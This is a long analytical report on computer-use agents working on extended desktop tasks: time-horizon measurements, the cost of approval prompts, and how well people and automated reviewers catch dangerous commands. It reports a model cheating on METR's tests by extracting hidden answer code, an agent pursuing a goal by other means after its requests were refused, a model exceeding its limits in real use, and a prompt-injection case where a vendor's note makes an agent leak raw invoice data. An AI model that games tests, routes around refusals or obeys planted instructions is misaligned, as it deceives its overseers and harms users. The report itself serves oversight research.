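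An agent with weak domain knowledge can produce work that looks right to a layperson but contains errors. One agent was asked to rebuild a support bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a program for designing machine parts. It read the drawing, wrote a script that produced a recognisable bracket by step 126, and revised the script twice. In the exported part, the holes and overall dimensions were largely correct, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter and the slots were inaccurate. The run took 202 steps and earned 35% of the credit. More steps would have helped only if the agent had known which dimensions to check.

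The expense claim failed partly because the agent did not check its work fully. It compared the charges with the bank record, but then submitted a report with a wrong detail in the daily allowance and images missing from the attachments. Checking the finished form against the policy could have exposed both faults.

The same run also shows forgotten state, the loss of details gathered earlier. The agent read the policy's account codes at step 9 but did not begin the new form until step 290. Yuan and colleagues attribute such losses to agents keeping details only in their compressed reasoning, where the details can disappear before the agent needs them. Forgetting is difficult to distinguish from failing to check in a single run, because an agent that reopened the policy before submitting could have corrected either.

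Forgetting and missed messages should become more common in longer runs, since there is more to remember and more time for things to change. Stale clicks and weak domain knowledge depend mainly on what the task contains rather than how long it is, which plausibly explains why desktop completion rates were already low for the shortest tasks and then changed little until tasks took people more than two hours.

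### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how agents perform on longer tasks is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in 2025. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human completion time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR expects an agent with a two-hour horizon to succeed half the time on tasks in its collection that take an expert two hours.

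The horizon measures how long tasks take human experts, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they succeed at. METR's experts start each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would, so someone who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

The measure became hard to use during 2026 as agents approached the limit of METR's tasks. In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the task collection and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that a correction to the fitting method in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on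 software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Cheating also made the horizon harder to estimate. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, June 2026) reported that OpenAI's model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating, and METR considered no figure in that range reliable.

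On 20 November, METR published a revised assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Time horizons continued to grow exponentially, but agents did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked agents to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

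Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about one human working week and says horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, since Faisal took them from another publication's account of METR's work.

Whether such horizons apply to ordinary work is disputed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Naam believes that automatically scored tests favour tidy problems. METR shares part of this concern and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole.

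### From software to the desktop

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the pattern found in software transfers only partly to desktop work. They measured each task's difficulty for people by the time it takes them, and its difficulty for agents by the average partial score of five models. The two measures agreed fairly well on long tasks, since 76.3% of those that take a person more than two hours were also hard for agents. But of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard.

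The direction of this result is believable, but the 11.1% is weak evidence. The percentages match a group of nine tasks, so 11.1% represents a single task. The definition of "easy" is also strict, requiring an average score above 0.7 across five models. These appear to include MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which earn about 22% of the credit on a typical task. If those two earned 22% on a task and the other three earned full marks, the average would be 0.69, still too low for the task to count as easy.

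The time a task takes people predicted how much work the agents did better than it predicted whether they succeeded. None of the tasks that are hard for people took agents 150 steps or fewer, compared with about a fifth of the easy ones.

If Faisal's figure is right, Astra succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take an expert a week. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes 1.6 hours, it probably finishes about a third. Strict scoring of the desktop tasks explains part of the difference. But Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents struggled with software tasks when they received no clear feedback or had to look for information. The expense claim presents both difficulties, because the agent has to find the employee number and the expense system accepts a wrong allowance without an error message.

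## What do confirmation requests cost?

A confirmation request delays the work by a few seconds if the user is at the desk and by hours if the user has gone home. Frequent requests also keep users from leaving an agent to work overnight and make it hard to run several agents at once. Agents still get something wrong in most hour-long desktop jobs, so users have a reason to accept some requests, but many choose not to, at least when the agent writes code.

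### Waiting for an answer

Suppose a task takes 300 tool calls and one call in ten needs approval. That share is plausible, since *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes a similar one at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. An engineer there built a filter that approved about 90% of his coding agent's actions as routine and sent the sensitive ones to a person. The table shows how much waiting the 30 requests add.

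| How the user answers | Time added to the run |
|---|---|
| All 30 within 15 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| 27 within 15 seconds, 3 after 10 minutes | 37 minutes |
| All 30 after 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| 29 within 15 seconds, 1 the next morning, after 9 hours | 9 hours 7 minutes |

In the second row, three slow answers account for 30 of the 37 minutes. The total depends much more on how often a request arrives while the user is away than on how fast the user clicks.

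Waiting for answers takes up a larger share of the run as agents get faster. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) described an agent that needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person under 30 seconds. Another run took more than 40 minutes for 50 steps. At that pace, 300 steps would take at least four hours, and 30 quick answers would lengthen the run by about 3%. If the same work took 40 minutes, OpenAI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra on a typical OSWorld 2.0 task, the same answers would lengthen it by 19%.

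A slow answer can also come too late to be useful. The agent asks based on a screenshot, but ten minutes later the website may have logged the user out or a new email may have changed the task. The agent then has to take another screenshot and perhaps ask again.

### Breaking off other work

With prompt answers, the 40-minute run takes 47.5 minutes, with a request about every minute and a half. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) tested a similar rate. They asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager clearing an inbox. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged every two minutes with a question. Some questions were about personnel, and others were unrelated to the emails, such as how many hot dogs a party of 240 would need.

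Participants worked faster when interrupted, finishing in about 20.5 minutes, excluding time spent on the interruptions, compared with 22.8 minutes when undisturbed. Their emails were slightly shorter but contained no more errors. However, their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. Related questions, about personnel, disrupted the work as much as unrelated ones, so an agent's request may be no less disruptive even if it concerns the user's current project.

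The experiment found strain that a count of lost minutes would miss. It probably understates how much interruptions disrupt more complicated work, since a participant who lost track of a two-line email could reread it. Each round lasted only about 20 minutes, and Mark and colleagues couldn't say whether the strain would fade or build up over a longer period.

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) instead used software to record 27 Microsoft employees doing their own work over two weeks, for a total of 2,267 hours. The employees received an average of 4.3 email alerts and 3.2 instant messages an hour. The agent in the example would produce about 38 requests an hour, five times as many as both combined.

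Iqbal and Horvitz counted an interruption as lasting until the person had properly resumed the original task, including any time spent in other programs on the way. By this definition, clicking "approve" may be the shortest part of the interruption. They also cite earlier experiments in which people took longer to resume a task when interrupted at a mentally demanding moment. Unlike a colleague, who can see that someone is concentrating and come back later, a confirmation request appears when the agent reaches the action, whatever the user is doing.

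### Catching up with the agent

A person who has spent ten minutes on other work can't judge whether an agent should click "Submit" without knowing what it has entered. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Sidekick*. Thirty participants solved two-digit sums while a desktop agent copied marks into a spreadsheet in a separate virtual machine. The researchers made the agent enter two wrong marks in each column of 16. Participants earned three points for each correct mark and lost 12 for each wrong one, so they had good reason to check.

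Participants scored 115 points on average when they did both jobs themselves, and 148 when they delegated to an agent that reported its progress in an ordinary chat window. The gain might have been larger if they hadn't had to monitor the agent, which one participant said "becomes an extra task". With the chat window, they switched tasks about 13 times in each eight-minute session and spent nearly 13 seconds per switch on the agent. If each switch was a visit to the agent, monitoring took close to three of the eight minutes.

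The researchers' system, Sidekick, shows a small coloured signal that turns from green to red as the agent runs into trouble, and replays recent actions when the user returns. With it, participants left 1.3 errors in the spreadsheet instead of 2.5, without looking at the agent significantly more often or for longer. A plain text summary in the corner of the screen did not help, and participants' scores with it were not reliably better than when they worked without an agent. These results come from short sessions with planted errors. The agent also never asked for approval, so the study measures the burden of keeping track of an agent, not of answering its requests.

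In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) timed 48 people as they checked the work of simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game in 8 to 16 steps. Checking whether the work so far was right took an average of 32 seconds per task, or 13% of the total time. Finding the mistake took another 22 seconds. Each check was 38% shorter when participants checked several times during the task instead of once at the end, because they had fewer steps to review each time.

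The person also has to know why the agent acted. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised web agents on a split screen, with the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. They had to divide their attention between the two, and neither side explained the agent's reasons. They were also frustrated when the agent chose between several acceptable options without asking, although one agent, OpenAI's Operator, did ask before sensitive actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists the agent's built-in assumptions among the things that make a computer-use agent hard to check. For example, a screenshot of a finished form doesn't show that the agent assumed four nights of meals rather than three.

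### Overnight and parallel runs

If an agent asks for confirmation of one call in ten, chosen at random, it makes nine calls on average before its first request. In the 40-minute example, that takes little more than a minute. A user who starts the job at 10 p.m. and goes to bed will probably find it stuck near the beginning the next morning. The timing of a request therefore matters a great deal. If the agent with the expense claim asks only before submitting at step 492, the researcher wakes up to a complete form, and the only loss is that the claim reaches the approver some hours later.

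Running agents in parallel multiplies the requests. An agent that makes 30 requests in 40 minutes of work runs for an average of 80 seconds between them. A person who takes 15 seconds to answer each request could keep six such agents going, but would spend 90 of every 95 seconds approving their actions. Even with four agents, approvals would take more than 60% of the person's time.

Customers in Vorwerck's article give up manual approval for these uses. The Nuro engineer usually has three or four coding sessions open at once. An agent he once started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left him three sets of code changes to review. Unlike an expense claim, the tasks his group gives overnight agents have a measurable score, so an agent can tell whether a change has helped without asking anyone.

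### How users get round the prompts

Most evidence on how people respond to confirmation requests in daily work is about coding agents, and much of it comes from Anthropic. The studies of desktop and browser agents described above took place under controlled conditions. Comparable records of how people respond to requests from Cowork or ChatGPT agent at work are hard to find.

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes two ways users could avoid these prompts. They could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that prevents dangerous actions, but then they had to configure each new capability. They could also turn off every permission check with a startup setting that has the word "dangerously" in its name.

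According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% had rules such as one that approves anything run through Python. Such a rule permits almost anything, since a Python script can delete files or send data over the internet. If both percentages refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

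Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. That figure is weak evidence of users' habits, since some may have done so only once, perhaps in a throwaway project. The share of interactive sessions that began with permissions bypassed, 25%, is a better guide. In those sessions, the user had given up the prompts before seeing what the agent would do.

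Another possible explanation, besides fatigue, is that a programmer who keeps every version of the code can undo most of an agent's mistakes, and may reasonably decide that the checks aren't worth the trouble. Users also approved 97% of the requests they saw, so nearly every pause left the agent's action unchanged.

These figures describe a product that has since changed. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On 22 October, the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

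### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the fullest account of how much freedom people give agents. It draws on records from Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build on Claude. The Claude Code records let Anthropic follow whole sessions, but they cover a single product that people use mainly for programming. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not join the individual calls into tasks.

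Anthropic defines a turn in Claude Code as the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall may reflect a doubling of users between January and mid-February, and the return from holiday projects to ordinary work.

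The rise was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. The company concludes that users' trust grew gradually, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Data from its own staff provide some support for this. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled, while they intervened an average of 3.3 times per session, down from 5.4.

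Experienced users were more likely to let Claude work without manual approval, but they also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in more than 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic believes experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

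The figures fit this interpretation but don't establish it. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been willing to take more risks from the start. Users who approve each action can also stop the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people stopped the agent less often overall. The Decoder summarized the same results by saying that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

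Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of these stops. Only 11% were requests for approval. Removing confirmation requests would therefore leave most of the agent's own stops in place, and an overnight run could still halt until the user answered a question.

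Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the actions in the API sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude also made these classifications. Manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%.

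The 0.8% figure may not apply to desktop work. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where one task can involve hundreds of harmless file edits. Anthropic could not always distinguish real actions from tests, and people may have reviewed actions later without Anthropic being able to see it. The data also cover only one company's models, mostly from before its agents began to control users' own screens. Forms, payments and messages to other people may be more common in office tasks than in programming.

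### Do fewer prompts mean more work?

Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests, which are code changes sent to colleagues for review. It doesn't explain how it made the comparison. These users chose the mode, so they may already have been the most productive or had the most suitable work. The count also leaves out how many pull requests reviewers rejected and how long they spent reviewing them.

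Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure covers all use of Claude Code, so it doesn't depend on who adopted auto mode early, but the article doesn't give a method for it either. It measures how often the agent stops, which auto mode is designed to change, not how much useful work gets done.

If nine times longer meant a ninth as many requests, the 300-call task would have three or four instead of 30. That would save less than seven minutes for a user who answers each request within 15 seconds, and almost four and a half hours for one who takes ten minutes. The benefit would go mainly to people who leave the agent alone, who are also the least able to notice a mistake as it happens.

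Pausing more often can shorten the job. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a few well-placed checks during the task cut the average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, because participants caught errors before the agent had built further steps on them. At those checks, participants judged whether the work so far was correct. A user who is asked only to approve the next command has much less chance of noticing a wrong figure entered 50 steps earlier.

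Some of auto mode's satisfied users still approve certain actions themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each call by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set the mode not to approve emails and Slack messages on its own. Vorwerck picked these customers to illustrate a product announcement, so they show only that dividing approvals between the user and auto mode can work.

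Limiting requests to irreversible actions would remove most of the waiting. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, a 300-call task would include two or three such actions. Confirming them would add less than a minute if the user were present and about 24 minutes if each answer took ten minutes. Overnight work would still be difficult because, if irreversible actions occurred at random, a 300-call run would have only a 9% chance of finishing without a request.

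## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Asking only about irreversible actions saves time, but it protects users only if they read and understand the request, and people often do neither. In three experiments from 2026, people who had to approve or refuse an agent's actions stopped from 14% to 76% of the harmful ones. The 14% figure comes from the experiment most like everyday use, in which one dangerous request appeared among many ordinary ones.

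Approval fatigue, the usual explanation, accounts for only some of the misses. Most people in that experiment approved the dangerous command even when it came early in the session.

### One harmful action in 1,000 prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. They may, but the rate alone is poor evidence of it, because nearly all the prompts probably deserved approval.

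Suppose 1,000 prompts include one harmful action. Four users might respond as follows.

| User | Prompts approved | Harmful action | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99.9% | stopped | 0 |
| Reads carefully and refuses when in doubt | 97.0% | stopped | 29 |
| Refuses only when the agent's approach is annoying | 97.0% | approved | 30 |
| Never reads | 100% | approved | 0 |

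The cautious user and the annoyed user approve requests at the same rate, but only the cautious user stops the harmful action. The user who never reads the requests comes closer to the ideal approval rate than either of them. The 97% approval rate would be informative only if we knew how many requests users should have refused.

A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. If the rate has risen since then, users may have become more careless, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

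The same arithmetic shows why people stop reading the prompts. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a user who spends 15 seconds on each prompt would need more than four hours to find it. At 30 requests per task, the user would see one harmful action in about 33 tasks. Someone who approves everything is right 999 times out of 1,000 and may not notice the mistake until the damage appears.

### Why people approve without looking

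Most prompts also look alike. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that the typical request in current products is a raw command on a single line. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that permissions were a worry at first, but the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

Researchers saw the same habit in computer security before agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Vance and others, who used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to show how people tune out repeated security warnings. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs without weighing them when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. How much attention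 people pay also depends heavily on the design of the warning.

People can miss a dangerous action even when they read the approval request carefully, because a command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of 290 incident reports partly to uninformative approval requests. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

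Sometimes users can't recognize a dangerous action without seeing the steps that led to it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a user who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

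Users also want the work to continue. A practitioner with three hours to deliver software told Salerno and colleagues that they wouldn't read anything and would test the result later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person who wants the agent's output is usually the person who has to guard against its mistakes. The paper suggests assigning the approval decision to someone who gains nothing by approving.

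Mitchell and colleagues connect these problems to older research on automation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practised and informed its operator is when something goes wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Users generally delegate work to an agent so that they can do something else.

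Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that people who oversee agents gradually lose the skills they need to do it. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence for this claim is largely self-reports and studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts. That explains why approving actions is hard, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it over months. There is better evidence that they get worse within a single session.

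### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic published the largest of the three experiments. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code.

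The testers stopped 143 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of them stopped a command, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

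With so many testers, chance explains little. The margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change. Breaks and shorter sessions would have prevented few of the testers' misses, because even if every tester had stayed as alert as those who saw the command early, the overall share stopped would have risen only from 13.6% to 17%.

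Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline is due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Testers also caught few of the commands that the automated reviewer missed. They stopped six of the 116 it let through, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

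### What could change the result

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people with their own files at risk might read more closely. This could change the 13.6% figure considerably, although people would have to do six and a half times better to match the automated reviewer. Anthropic found that, among real work sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and another model graded the harm.

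The testers' skill is also uncertain. Anthropic's text describes them as professional testers, but the chart caption that Willison quotes calls them developers. If many of them couldn't read a shell command, the results would apply less to programmers and might apply more to office workers using a desktop agent, who can't read one either.

Anthropic doesn't report a false-block rate, the share of harmless actions refused, for the testers or the automated reviewer. This rate matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It couldn't make the testers' result look better, but it could make it look worse. If they also refused 14% of harmless commands, they weren't telling dangerous commands from harmless ones at all. The rate matters more for the automated reviewer, whose 89% would be less impressive if it also blocked a lot of useful work.

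Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated reviewer, and it published the experiment in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands. If they resembled those the reviewer was built to block, its 89% catch rate is too high. The testers still approved 910 commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. Willison, an independent programmer, accepted that constantly asking for approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, but noted the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

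Only two limitations could overturn the finding about people. The testers had nothing real at stake, and their skill is uncertain. The missing false-block rate and Anthropic's commercial interest mainly affect how much to trust the replacement.

### Users push back on plans

People evidently don't approve everything an agent asks them to approve. Anthropic reports that users refuse 3% of single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

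A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language. If the expense agent planned to claim three nights' lodging, the researcher would know that the stay lasted four. A request to click on a form field would not reveal the mistake. Refusing a plan also wastes less work because the agent has not started.

Many of the rejections behind the 39% figure probably come from users who want a different approach, so it doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong direction, while 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky command. Plan approval may therefore work well for checking whether the agent has understood the job, but poorly for checking what it does later.

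### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. These answers could overlap. A third said they had become less careful over time.

If every practitioner who claims to read carefully did so and recognised the dangerous commands, people would catch close to half of all dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers caught a seventh. The two groups differ, so the gap doesn't prove that practitioners overrate themselves, but it is a reason to treat their self-reports with caution. About 77% of practitioners also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

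The interviews show that people start paying attention again when a request is alarming enough. One practitioner, who found reading every request exhausting, still noticed when an agent asked to delete the C drive. The same person once refused several requests from another agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still complying with the refusals. Even a careful refusal may block one command without preventing the agent from pursuing the same goal by other means.

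Wu and colleagues asked whether people who check an agent's code carefully are equally careful about its actions. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, but the difference is too small to be reliable. The measure covers seven types of action, including internet access, so approving one of them freely can be sensible. But 21% often approved access to passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

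Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowledge probably doesn't cause carelessness, and a survey taken at one time can't explain the link. But the result suggests that warning users about incidents won't be enough to make them review actions closely.

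### When harmful requests are common

People outside software did much better in two smaller experiments, but those experiments contained far more harmful requests.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Harmful requests | Harmful stopped | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one per session | 13.6% | not given |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
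| Hossain and colleagues, prompt showing the consequence | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Among participants who were asked to approve each action, only 21% let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding the airport call, which many people would welcome, these participants stopped about 68% of the excess actions. The catch rate therefore depends partly on which actions the experimenter counts as excessive.

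Another group in Yan's study saw only ten of the 18 requests, because a model had already approved eight harmless ones. They stopped 53.9% of the excess actions, no more than people who saw all 18. The session was so short that seeing fewer requests probably relieved little fatigue.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better approval prompts help people catch unsafe requests. Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 43% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and 33% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. A fourth version used the same facts to state the action's consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and volunteers approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from adding the information. The further drop from 33% to 24% could be chance, since each version had only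 20 reviewers.

Better prompts also took longer to read. The median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, so 30 requests would take almost 17 minutes instead of eight.

These catch rates would be hard to sustain in ordinary use. Among 1,000 prompts with one harmful action, reviewers with the conventional prompt would refuse about 83 harmless actions and have a 45% chance of stopping the harmful one. With the consequence prompt, they would refuse about 142 and have a 76% chance. Either way, they would refuse roughly 185 harmless actions for each harmful one they stopped. Few users would keep refusing so many harmless actions for long, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. A desktop user's catch rate is probably well below 45% and could be near Anthropic's figure, but nobody has measured it on people's own files when harmful actions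 are rare.

### Watching an agent use websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* comes closer to desktop work. Its 22 participants completed eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing another eight. They could pause the recording, or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent. Each of the 16 websites contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data.

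People supervising the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the websites and less often on two. Everyone avoided it on the other four. The largest gain was on the ticked box, which 80% avoided with the agent and 33% alone. But Operator had stopped to ask the user in that task, so the gain doesn't show that watching works without such a request. With about 11 people per website in each condition, the individual percentages are also rough.

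Participants often protected themselves without understanding the threat, by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Otherwise they mostly accepted its choices, and they noticed fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone. One said that the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones." This suggests that a person supervising the expense claim would notice a wrong figure more easily than a receipt the agent never opened.

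In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. This offers some support for asking rarely, and about actions that people recognise as important, though the sessions lasted only about an hour and no real money was at stake.

### Where a person should still approve

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Its automated reviewer missed 11% of the commands in the experiment, and the company has reported a 17% miss rate on real actions that went beyond the user's wishes, as *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes. Such a miss rate may be acceptable for files with backups, but hardly for a payroll transfer.

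Anthropic's experiment also tested the kind of danger that software detects best, a command that looks harmful to anyone who can read it. In office work, the dangerous action is often an ordinary one with a wrong detail, such as a payment to last year's supplier. An automated reviewer can't block that payment without information that the supplier has changed, and the user may be the only one who knows. The six extra commands that testers caught therefore provide little evidence about such cases.

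For these actions, the request should describe the effect in the user's terms. At step 492, the researcher can't tell from "Click at 512, 742?" what the click will do. With "Send this claim to the approver, with five expenses and three attachments?", the researcher can at least notice that two receipts may be missing. The harness should take those numbers from the form itself, since an agent that forgot an attachment may also describe the claim wrongly. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could mislead the reviewer, so users need a way to open the evidence behind it.

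An organisation that relies on human approval can also test how well its reviewers catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work and using the misses to decide when a reviewer needs a break or more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. But an accounts office that occasionally sent its approver a claim with a known fault would learn how often the approver catches such faults, which it can't learn from the approval rate.

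## What goes wrong when an agent works unattended for hours or days?

A person who approves a harmful action may still notice the result and stop the agent. In an unattended run, nobody sees the damage until the run ends, and sometimes not for months. In a longer run, an agent also takes more actions that could do harm, has more time to lose track of its instructions, meets more obstacles to bypass, and reads more text from strangers.

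Most long runs probably end without serious harm, but the published tests and incident reports aren't enough to estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary desktop work. One model that scored perfectly on a test of staying within limits later exceeded its limits in actual use.

### More actions, more chances of harm

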